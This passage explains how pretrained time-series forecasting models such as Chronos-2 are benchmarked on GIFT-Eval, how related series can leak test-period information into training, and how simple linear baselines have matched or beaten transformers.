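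Salesforce published a larger benchmark, GIFT-Eval, later that year, with about 144,000 series from 23 data sets. In October 2025, Amazon reported that the average scaled error of its newer model, Chronos-2, was about 30% below that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. This is a substantial gain, but the seasonal naive forecast is a weak baseline. In M4, averaging the forecasts of three exponential smoothing methods already gave errors about 10% below those of Naive2.

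These scores are reliable only if the developers did not train the model on the test data. Public data sets circulate widely, so GIFT-Eval's public ranking flags models whose training data may overlap with the test data.

Removing identical series still leaves related ones from which a model can learn about the test period. Suppose a developer trains a model on one region's electricity demand up to the end of 2020 and tests it on a neighbouring region's demand in 2020. The model has learned from the first region how demand fell during the pandemic closures, which no forecaster could have known in January 2020. Only testing on observations made after training ended rules this out.

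On such data, the advantage can disappear, as it did for TimesFM-3 on macroeconomic series. In the volatility tests, even the best pretrained model only slightly outperformed a simple linear regression.

Large networks trained separately on each data set have also been less accurate than simple linear models. In 2022, Ailing Zeng and colleagues compared linear forecasts with several transformers, the type of network behind most language models. On nine common data sets, including electricity use, traffic and weather, a single linear layer was more accurate than all of the transformers, often by a wide margin. Later transformers did better, but forecasters had used these data sets for years without comparing their models with such a simple benchmark.
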